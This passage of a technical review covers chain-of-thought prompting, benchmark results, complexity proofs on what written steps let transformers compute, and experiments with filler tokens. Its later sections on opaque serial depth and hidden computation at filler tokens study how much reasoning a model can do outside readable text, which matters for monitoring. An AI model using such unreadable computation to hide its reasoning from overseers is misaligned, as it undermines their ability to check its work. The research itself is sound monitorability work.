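The eight examples might have taught the models how to solve such problems. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a model could solve them without examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then fed the resulting text back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final number.

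A step-by-step prompt without worked examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% for the same 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had used, and from 12.5% to 43.0% for PaLM. GPT-3 reached 48.7% with eight worked examples that included steps, but only 15.6% with eight examples that didn't. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting the model to write steps at all, which GPT-3 must already have learned to do during training.

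Kojima and colleagues tried 16 opening phrases on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Without any of them, GPT-3 scored 17.7%.

| Opening words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
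| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

"First," worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step", even though it doesn't mention thinking. This is evidence against reading the longer phrase as a request to the model to reflect on its own thinking. A list of steps is a natural way to continue either prompt. "Let's think" without the steps scored about 20 points lower. Adding unrelated sentences made little difference, so extra words in the prompt don't help by themselves.

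The phrase had some of the same limits as the worked examples. It did little for small models, and on AddSub, an easier set of addition and subtraction problems, it lowered GPT-3's score from 72.2% to 69.6%. The model also sometimes reached the right answer, then continued with unnecessary steps and changed it to a wrong one, which suggests it was not monitoring its work well enough to stop at the right point.

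### The same benchmark with newer models

By the spring of 2023, a step-by-step prompt had already failed to improve ChatGPT's arithmetic in one test. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) tested the model on 401 calculations. ChatGPT got 74% right when the prompt was just "Calculate:" and 66% when it was instructed to solve the equation step by step. The outputs showed that "Calculate:" was enough to make ChatGPT write out the steps for long expressions, while it answered easy ones directly.

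Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Mistral's Mathstral is tuned for mathematics, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 are general-purpose models. The researchers compared four kinds of prompt: the bare question, the question with "Let's think step by step", worked examples from the GSM8K training set, and examples that each model had written itself with the help of that phrase. For prompts with examples, they varied the number from 1 to 16, and the table gives the best result.

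| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| The model's own examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

With the standard method of 2022, Mathstral scored about ten points lower than with no prompt at all. The difference for Qwen was only one point. The paper's text overstates this difference because it gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with dataset examples, although the paper's own results go up to 87.6%. The phrase still raised Llama's score by 14 points.

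Pushkin and colleagues show why with a problem about mixing drinks, chosen to bring out the difference. Given only the question, Mathstral worked through the quantities and reached the correct answer, 15 liters. Llama answered "16 liters" first and then explained. Its explanation reached 15 at one point but then returned to justifying 16. Putting the answer before the reasoning had also failed in Wei and colleagues' ablation, but there the prompt called for that order, whereas Llama used it unprompted. The phrase presumably helps Llama by making it write the steps before the answer.

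The researchers explain Mathstral's loss as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Worked examples show a model how to write steps, but they also push it to copy someone else's style and format. A model that already writes good steps gets only the distraction. The scores support this explanation. Mathstral lost very little when it was given its own examples, so the loss came from the human-written solutions rather than from having examples in the prompt.

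They also predict that even "Let's think step by step" will eventually do more harm than good. Their data don't show this yet, since the phrase still added 2.3 points for both Mathstral and Qwen.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested worked examples on a range of models, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On both GSM8K and MATH, the stronger models generally did as well or better without examples. Examples written by more advanced models, such as DeepSeek-R1, worked better than traditional ones but rarely better than no examples. Weaker or older models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, still clearly benefited from examples. Every prompt, including those without examples, contained the instruction "Please reason step by step", so the study did not test whether the instruction itself still helps.

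Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, and the models put little weight on the examples in the attention patterns the team examined. But "ignore" may be too strong, because the examples evidently changed which GSM8K problems Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got wrong, even though its accuracy was almost the same with eight examples as with none. It got 91 problems wrong both with and without examples, 92 only without them and 91 only with them.

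Both studies also found that examples can appear to improve reasoning when they only improve formatting. The usual scoring software looks for the answer in a particular place or format. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% under Pushkin and colleagues' automatic scoring rule, because 96.5% of its answers were in the wrong format. When they asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number, the same solutions scored 86.9%. With 16 examples, the automatic score rose to 81.1%, mostly because the formatting improved. Cheng and colleagues found a similar fault in a widely used evaluation program, which took the last number in the text as the answer. Once they corrected it, the apparent advantage of examples disappeared.

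### The value of the prompt and the value of the steps

A step-by-step prompt can stop helping a model even when writing out the steps still helps. The steps help if the model does better when it writes them than when it answers directly, whereas the prompt helps if the model does better with it than with the question alone.

Suppose that a model, given only the question, writes steps first in a share s of cases. Its accuracy is A_steps when it does so and A_direct when it doesn't. A prompt that makes it write steps every time then adds

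(1 − s) × (A_steps − A_direct)

to its accuracy. If the model scores 90% with steps and 40% without, the steps are worth 50 points. The prompt is worth all 50 if the model never writes steps by itself, but only 5 if it already does so nine times out of ten. Developers have trained newer models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, so s has moved towards one. The formula is a simplification, because it assumes that the steps are equally good whatever prompt produced them. Mathstral's loss with dataset examples shows that this isn't always true.

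The gains reported in 2022 can't be compared directly with later ones because the baselines differ. Wei and colleagues' baseline used examples that gave only the answers, and Kojima and colleagues began the model's reply with words like "The answer is". Both baselines pushed the model to answer at once, so the large gains from 2022 roughly measure the effect of writing out steps. Pushkin and colleagues' baseline doesn't restrict the reply, so the model may write out steps without being prompted. Their small gains therefore don't show that written steps have stopped helping.

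*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by telling 14 newer models either to think step by step or to give the answer immediately. Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy on GSM8K by up to 66.9 percentage points, more than any model had gained in 2022. The paper found little or no gain on many tasks outside mathematics and logic.

A prompt can still affect a model's accuracy by changing how much it writes. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a series of instructions, from one that encouraged it to skip steps to one that asked it to show them all. The model made the fewest errors on GSM8K when its reasoning was of intermediate length. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compared the written reasoning of four much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems.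 It found that the models' reasoning differed much more in total length than in the length of a single step.

The models studied by Pushkin and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues are small by current standards and date from 2024 or earlier. GSM8K is also no longer a demanding test, since a 7-billion-parameter model now solves over 90% of it. Its problems have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. The results of these two studies may therefore not apply to the strongest current models or to harder problems.

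## What written steps add to a transformer: the proofs

Experiments can show that models get more problems right when they write out steps, but not whether the steps are necessary, because a larger or better-trained model might manage without them. Theorists have therefore tried to prove what a transformer can compute with a given number of written tokens, and what it cannot compute without them. Their work also helps distinguish two benefits of written steps that the experiments did not separate. The text stores intermediate results, and it lets the network perform more operations in sequence.

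### Five cards and a list of swaps

Suppose five cards lie on a table in the order A B C D E, and someone reads out a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges the cards in two positions. The task is to give the final order.

| Positions to swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |

This is easy for a model that writes down the order after every swap. For each new line it needs only the previous line and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case, however long the list is.

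A model that answers directly has to process the whole list with a fixed number of layers. It could use fewer layers than swaps by merging neighboring swaps into pairs in the first layer, pairs into fours in the second, and so on. Ten rounds of merging are enough for 1,000 swaps, and twenty for a million. But the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays the same, so for any given network, some lists are too long for this method.

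There is a better shortcut for four cards, because their rearrangements break down into simpler operations that work like counting, and a network of fixed depth can count a list of any length. The rearrangements of five cards don't break down in this way, so theorists use five.

### Four classes of problems

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources they require grow with the input length, n. Two of the classes that matter here are defined using circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen in sequence. In both classes, the total number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

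- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. A gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC0.
- NC1 lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs. The five-card problem is in NC1, because merging in pairs solves it.
- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, enough for a few counters or pointers into the input. Following one card through a deck of any size is in L, since the computer only has to remember where the card is and how far down the list it has read.
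- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n. Working out the output of a circuit gate by gate is in P.

Each class contains the ones before it. Most researchers believe all four are different, but nobody has proved even that TC0 differs from P.

The five-card problem is among the hardest in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1986 that a very simple circuit can translate any other NC1 problem into it. So if fixed-depth circuits could solve the five-card problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

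### How many steps allow how much

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it writes before answering. They had shown earlier that a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC0. The table gives the 2023 results, with the number of steps for a 1,000-token input as an example.

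| Written steps | If n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | Only problems in L |
| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | At least everything that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine reads its input once from start to end and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Such a machine can solve the five-card problem, with one state for each of the 120 orders. A transformer can therefore solve it with about as many written steps as there are swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can solve it for lists of every length without written steps. A transformer can also determine whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets in about n² written steps, and this problem probably lies outside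 L.

A logarithmic number of steps adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any problem for which it would help, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that it doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0. A model that writes ten tokens, with two choices for each, can produce only 1,024 different texts. A circuit can check all of them at the same time and pick the one the model would have written, without working through the tokens one after another. With 1,000 tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, far too many to check this way.

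Merrill and Sabharwal's general result compares transformers with Turing machines, the simple idealized computers that theorists use to measure time. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) the problems that some transformer can solve with about t written tokens. Apart from logarithmic factors,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Here ⊆ means that the first set lies within the second, or equals it. The right-hand side follows from counting operations. The transformer processes n + t tokens, and each can attend to all earlier ones, so the number of operations is roughly (n + t)².

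### Written tokens as the tape of a Turing machine

To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal described a transformer that imitates any given Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The transformer's token for that step records these three things.

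The text logs only the changes to the tape, never a copy of the whole tape. Suppose the tape head writes a 5 on square 1 and moves right, writes a 7 on square 2 and moves right, then writes a 1 on square 3 and moves left. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves and gets square 2. It then finds the most recent token that records a write to square 2, which gives the 7. Recchia's long-division model had to write out a "look" action to get a symbol back, but this construction uses attention instead.

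The hard part is to make attention find an exact match between two numbers, such as the head's present position q and an earlier position k. Merrill and Sabharwal convert each number x into a vector that points in the direction (x, 1, −x, −1) and has length 1. Multiplying two such vectors gives

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 only if q and k are the same. For 3 and 4 the result is 0.997. For 100 and 101 it is 0.999999995, so a longer text requires more precise arithmetic. The proof assumes that the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It also assumes that attention puts all its weight on the best matches, and it slightly changes the way transformers normalize their vectors. Not all of these assumptions are essential. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the field, cite a recent proof that transformers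 with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if they may write as much as they like.

### Storage and sequence

The card problem shows that extra storage differs from extra sequential computation. It needs almost no storage, since seven bits are enough to record any of the 120 orders, and a model could erase each order after writing the next.

To answer a problem with 1,000 swaps directly, a model must do 1,000 table look-ups, each depending on the result of the one before, in a limited number of layers. It has enough space, since every layer produces at least 1,000 vectors and a single vector has room for many orders. It also has enough total computing power, since each layer compares about half a million pairs of tokens. Writing an order down feeds it back into the first layer, which Li and colleagues describe as resetting its depth to zero. They offer the same reason for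 LaMDA's failure to benefit from writing dots, which carry no result back.

Other problems also need storage. A Turing machine may return to a square it last wrote on thousands of steps earlier, and the token recording that symbol must still be available. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a limit on memory. A computer needs memory for at most about t tokens, plus a few counters, to imitate a transformer with t written steps, because it can store the text and recompute the network's vectors whenever it needs them.

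The text therefore does more than serve as working memory. In the card problem, the written orders help mainly because they let the network continue from a finished result. The amount of information they hold helps very little. None of this involves metacognition, because the model can look up each new order without assessing its own progress.

### Small transformers with and without steps

Li and colleagues proved a result for circuits similar to Merrill and Sabharwal's. A transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing the output of one gate at a time. This works even if the network's arithmetic has a fixed number of digits, as in real computers. Without written steps, a transformer of this kind can't determine whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The advantage of written steps in this case doesn't depend on an unproved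 conjecture. However, the construction uses different weights for each input length, because the network has to contain the circuit's wiring.

They also trained small transformers with different numbers of layers. In one task, the model read a list of random rearrangements of five numbers and had to give their combined effect. Any such rearrangement can be made with at most four swaps, so this is essentially the card problem.

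Written steps could help here only because they provide more information during training, which was the confound in Recchia's experiment. Li and colleagues therefore compared three groups of models. One learned to give only the final answer, and a second learned to write the running result after each rearrangement. A third learned to predict the same running results while reading the list but never got them back as input, so it had the extra information without the written steps.

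Even with the extra information, accuracy without written steps mostly stayed around 20%, which is what a model would get by guessing one of five numbers. Models that wrote out the steps solved the task as long as they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

The researchers found a similar pattern in two other tasks that seem to require sequential work, and a single layer was again enough with written steps. One task was to work out the output of a circuit, and the other was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. Starting from 5, with the prime 101, this gives 25, 19 and 58. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that parallel computers can't speed up this kind of calculation much.

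The fourth task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, is in TC0. Shallow models with the extra training information did well on lists of moderate length without written steps, though written steps still helped on long lists. The results support the theory, since the models needed written steps most on the tasks that are hard to do in parallel.

However, the experiment can't confirm that the steps are necessary. A deep enough network could merge the rearrangements in pairs, without written steps, on any list short enough to use in training. The models that scored 20% may have failed because training didn't find that method.

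### A hierarchy of chain lengths

If n steps let a transformer solve more problems than log n steps, do still longer chains always add something? Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved in November that they do, provided the length grows by some power, however small. For any ε greater than zero and any well-behaved number of steps r that is at least n,

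CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and something more. For example, some problems are solvable with n^1.01 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n steps.

The proof begins with Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison. A Turing machine can imitate a transformer with r steps in at most r³ time, and a transformer with r³ steps can imitate a Turing machine that runs for r³ time. Repeating the argument gives a chain:

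CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r³) ⊆ CoT(r³) ⊆ TIME(r⁹) ⊆ CoT(r⁹)

The time hierarchy theorem, from 1965, shows that Turing machines can solve more problems in r⁹ time than in r³ time. Transformers can therefore solve more problems with r⁹ written steps than with r steps.

To get from the ninth power down to 1.01, Le and colleagues use padding, which adds meaningless symbols to the input. If a problem takes n² steps on an input of n tokens, 1,000 tokens take a million steps. Adding a million meaningless symbols leaves the work about the same but raises n to about a million, so the problem now takes only about n steps. They use padding to show that if r^1.01 steps were no better than r, then r^1.02 steps would be no better either, nor would r^1.04 or r^1.08. The part of the exponent above 1 doubles each time, so after ten doublings the exponent is above 9, which contradicts the first result.

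This theorem doesn't rest on any unproved conjecture. But a transformer that writes more tokens also performs more operations in total, and the time hierarchy theorem is about that total, so the result doesn't show that the extra operations have to happen in sequence, as the card problem seems to require. It also shows only that suitable problems exist, without identifying a familiar one. Le and colleagues leave open what happens below n steps, and whether multiplying the number of steps by a logarithmic factor would add anything.

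### The status of TC0 and NC1

The claim that no transformer can solve the five-card problem without written steps still depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), from January, describes that difference as widely believed but unproven. A proof still did not look close in June, when nobody had found a specific problem that was provably out of reach for TC0 circuits of more than a small depth, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026). In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

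AI systems then settled several old questions in complexity theory that autumn. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the classes VP and VNP differ. These classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers. The proofs show that such circuits need more than a polynomial number of gates to compute the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix. This result concerns the size of circuits for a much harder problem, so it doesn't determine whether a circuit of fixed depth can follow five cards. Whether TC0 and NC1 differ still appears to be an open question.

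If the two classes turned out to be equal, some transformer of fixed depth, perhaps a very wide one, could solve the five-card problem without written steps. The result that n written steps are enough would still hold, and so would the hierarchy of chain lengths.

### What training finds

Proofs that a transformer can solve a problem show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. Proofs that a transformer can't solve a problem also apply to trained models, because training can't find weights that don't exist. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that rewarding correct final answers can lead a transformer to reason in steps, but only with the right training data.

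Models also fail at problems that the theorems allow them to solve directly. Adding a list of numbers and multiplying two long numbers are both in TC0. The large models that Sinha and colleagues tested failed at all but short sums when they answered directly. Bai and colleagues showed that suitable weights for multiplication exist, but ordinary training failed to find them. School word problems take only a few simple steps, far fewer than the dozens of layers in a large model.

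The theorems' limits therefore probably don't explain most of the gains on arithmetic and word problems. It seems more likely that models learn a series of easy written steps more readily than an equivalent computation inside the network. The theorems matter more for tasks with many steps that each depend on the one before.

The results also depend on how theorists model a transformer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists the type of attention, the position encoding and the arithmetic precision among the choices that matter. Precision also affects real models. Li and colleagues note that the 16-bit number format in Meta's Llama 2 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so the model can't give exactly equal attention to 257 tokens.

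### How much computation fits between two tokens

The theorems assume that a network's depth is fixed but don't specify it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to estimate it for real models. Its measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest sequence of operations a model can perform without passing through something a person can read. In an ordinary transformer, only the tokens are readable, so the measure covers a single forward pass.

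The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, don't simply count layers, because it is unclear what should count as a layer in an unusual design. They break the network down into operations on one or two numbers and count the longest path. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because two of the three additions can happen at the same time. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

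- The first hidden layer has depth 2, for a multiplication and a simple function applied to the result.
- The second has depth 4, for a multiplication, two rounds of addition and the same function.
- The output has depth 3, for a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The total is 9. The definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, but that circuit is generally too hard to find, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these figures depend only slightly on the text length, T.

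| Model | Upper bound on depth | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the depth of the largest model. Depth counts individual additions and multiplications, and looking up a single new card order would use many of them, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean that the model can take thousands of reasoning steps in one forward pass. But each written token allows another forward pass of about the same depth.

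The figure could be much higher for other designs. Some experimental models feed their final vector back into the network instead of choosing a word. If nobody can read those vectors, the depth is multiplied by the number of times the model does this. A model with an unreadable memory that lasts from one query to the next has no fixed limit on its depth.

DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, is an example of how much the definition of "readable" matters. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing both tokens and vectors from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the ordinary Gemma model it is based on.

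| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the intermediate states | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third. Engels and colleagues also replaced the vectors with information about only the eight most probable tokens at each position, and the model did just as well on their benchmarks. That supports the lower figure, at least for this model. Smaller differences between models' estimates mean less. The larger Gemma 4 31B has an upper bound of only 13,750, and the software used for these estimates gave results about 28% higher than hand calculations for Gemma 3.

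Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set stricter rules for what counts as readable. The model must have learned the tokens from text or other material that people can understand, and developers must not have added new kinds of output or turned the tokens into a code for something else. Text that becomes garbled during later training still counts, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

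L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 4,900. Doubling the text adds 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. The researchers allow more complex operations at each step than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

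By this measure, no model with published weights that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. Outsiders can't calculate the depth of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible reason, but the cause is still unclear.

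## Replacing the steps with dots, errors or nonsense

Proofs about transformers show what a model could do with written steps, but not whether a trained model does it. Researchers can test this by altering the text before the answer. If the steps serve as memory, changing them should change the answer.

### A subtotal changed from 12 to 15

A researcher asks a model how many pens Mia has if she starts with 7 and buys 3 boxes of 4. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12". Before it adds the 7, the researcher changes the 12 to 15 and lets it continue. If the model uses the text as storage, it adds 7 to 15 and answers 22. If the steps help only by giving the network more forward passes, or only by making the text look like the start of a worked solution, it should still answer 19, because the edit changes neither the length nor the format of the text.

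Other changes can separate extra computation from format.

| Text before the answer | If steps are storage | If steps are extra computation | If only format matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 × 4 = 15 | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 × 2 = 10 (from another problem) | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| A row of dots | No better than without steps | 19 | No better than without steps |

These predictions assume the model needs some help with the problem, so real experiments use harder problems. An answer of 19 after the edit is also hard to interpret. The model may have detected the error in the 15 and corrected it to 12, in which case it did use the text. Or the vectors at "3 × 4 =" may already have contained the product, so the model could use 12 without relying on the edited token.

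*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes comparing a direct answer with answers that follow the model's own steps, correct steps from elsewhere, slightly corrupted steps, and irrelevant text of the same length. The paper contains no experiments, and most published studies make only one or two of these comparisons.

### Dots in place of steps

Dots gave LaMDA no benefit in 2022. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, as did *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) for another Anthropic model. But training had given these models no reason to learn to use dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use them.

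The main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero if you add each column separately and keep only the last digit. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers do, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, which both end in 0. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs, so a written solution lists the sum of every pair. The model then only has to find a third number that brings one of those sums to zero.

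A network can do the same with dots. In one layer, the vector at each dot encodes the sum of one pair of numbers. The next layer tests whether a third number brings that sum to zero. At the answer token, the network then determines whether any dot had a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, it got 100% right with dots. Models trained to answer directly got 66%, close to chance on this test, even after five times as much training. To check that the network used the dots, they froze all but the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

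The model learned to use the dots only with special training. Half of its examples contained dots and the other half contained the written sums of pairs, which show how to split the problem into independent parts. With dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71%, no better than direct answering. When the researchers instead used written solutions in which each step depended on an earlier one, as steps in human solutions usually do, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine training runs.

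Dots let a model do more computation in parallel but no more in sequence, because a dot, unlike a written step, brings no result back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer still can't solve problems outside TC0 if the number of dots grows as a fixed power of the input length. Dots therefore could not replace the written card orders on long lists of swaps, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

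### Filler and repeated questions in newer models

Some newer models benefit from meaningless text, or filler, without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 competition problems, mostly fairly easy, and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right without filler and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Dots and lorem ipsum placeholder text worked about as well, but filler didn't help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

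The prompt explained that the filler would give the model extra space, which might have helped by itself. When Greenblatt kept the explanation but left out the filler, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%. With the filler but no explanation, it scored 50.4%, so the gain came from the filler tokens. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the problems, an improvement about eight times as large as the one from filler.

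Greenblatt initially described the result as very basic metacognition, because the network apparently has to determine what to compute at each filler token. After readers questioned this, Greenblatt agreed that another term would have been better. The experiment shows that the network can use extra positions, but doesn't test whether it monitors its own work.

Repeating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5's score to 51.2%, about the same as filler. Weaker models often gained more from repetition. Repetition may help for a different reason than filler does. Each word can attend only to the words before it, so the model processes the start of a question without the end. When the question is repeated, every word in the second copy can attend to the whole question.

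Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, compared repeating the prompt with padding it with periods in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models did not reason in steps, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and lowered it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods did not help. The gain from repetition was especially large when the model had to find the 25th name in a list that came before the question, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21% to 97%. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, and Leviathan and colleagues note that such reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway.

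*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on expressions with five to seven operations and on products of two four-digit numbers. The filler was again a list of numbers, this time from 1 to about 100. These are the scores of six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
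|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, while GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. Both results are less reliable because the researchers could not insert the filler into these models' replies themselves, which may have skewed the samples.

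The kind of filler also mattered, which extra computation alone doesn't explain. For Qwen3-235B, the types of filler that lowered accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had ten. With the larger Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model wrote long texts instead of short answers.

Baherwani and colleagues also prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. Qwen3-235B still did better with filler on multiplication problems when it was given no worked examples. The network could not have used the filler positions to work on the question, so here the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the network distributes its attention. A higher score with filler therefore does not prove hidden reasoning.

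### What the network stores at the filler tokens

Looking inside the network provides better evidence. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question did not help.

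The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to the vectors in its middle layers to see which tokens those vectors would make most likely. They asked DeepSeek for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually still there, but the sum was missing.

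Even if researchers can read a number in the vectors, the model may not use it to reach its answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed in only one fact, such as whose age to add to 93, and copied the keys and values stored at the dots from one question to the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the question they were copied from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This is the same kind of test as changing 12 to 15, but it changes the value in the vectors instead of the words.

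In sums of two facts, copying the vectors at only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying them at all positions. Copying the vectors at the other 41 positions had little effect.

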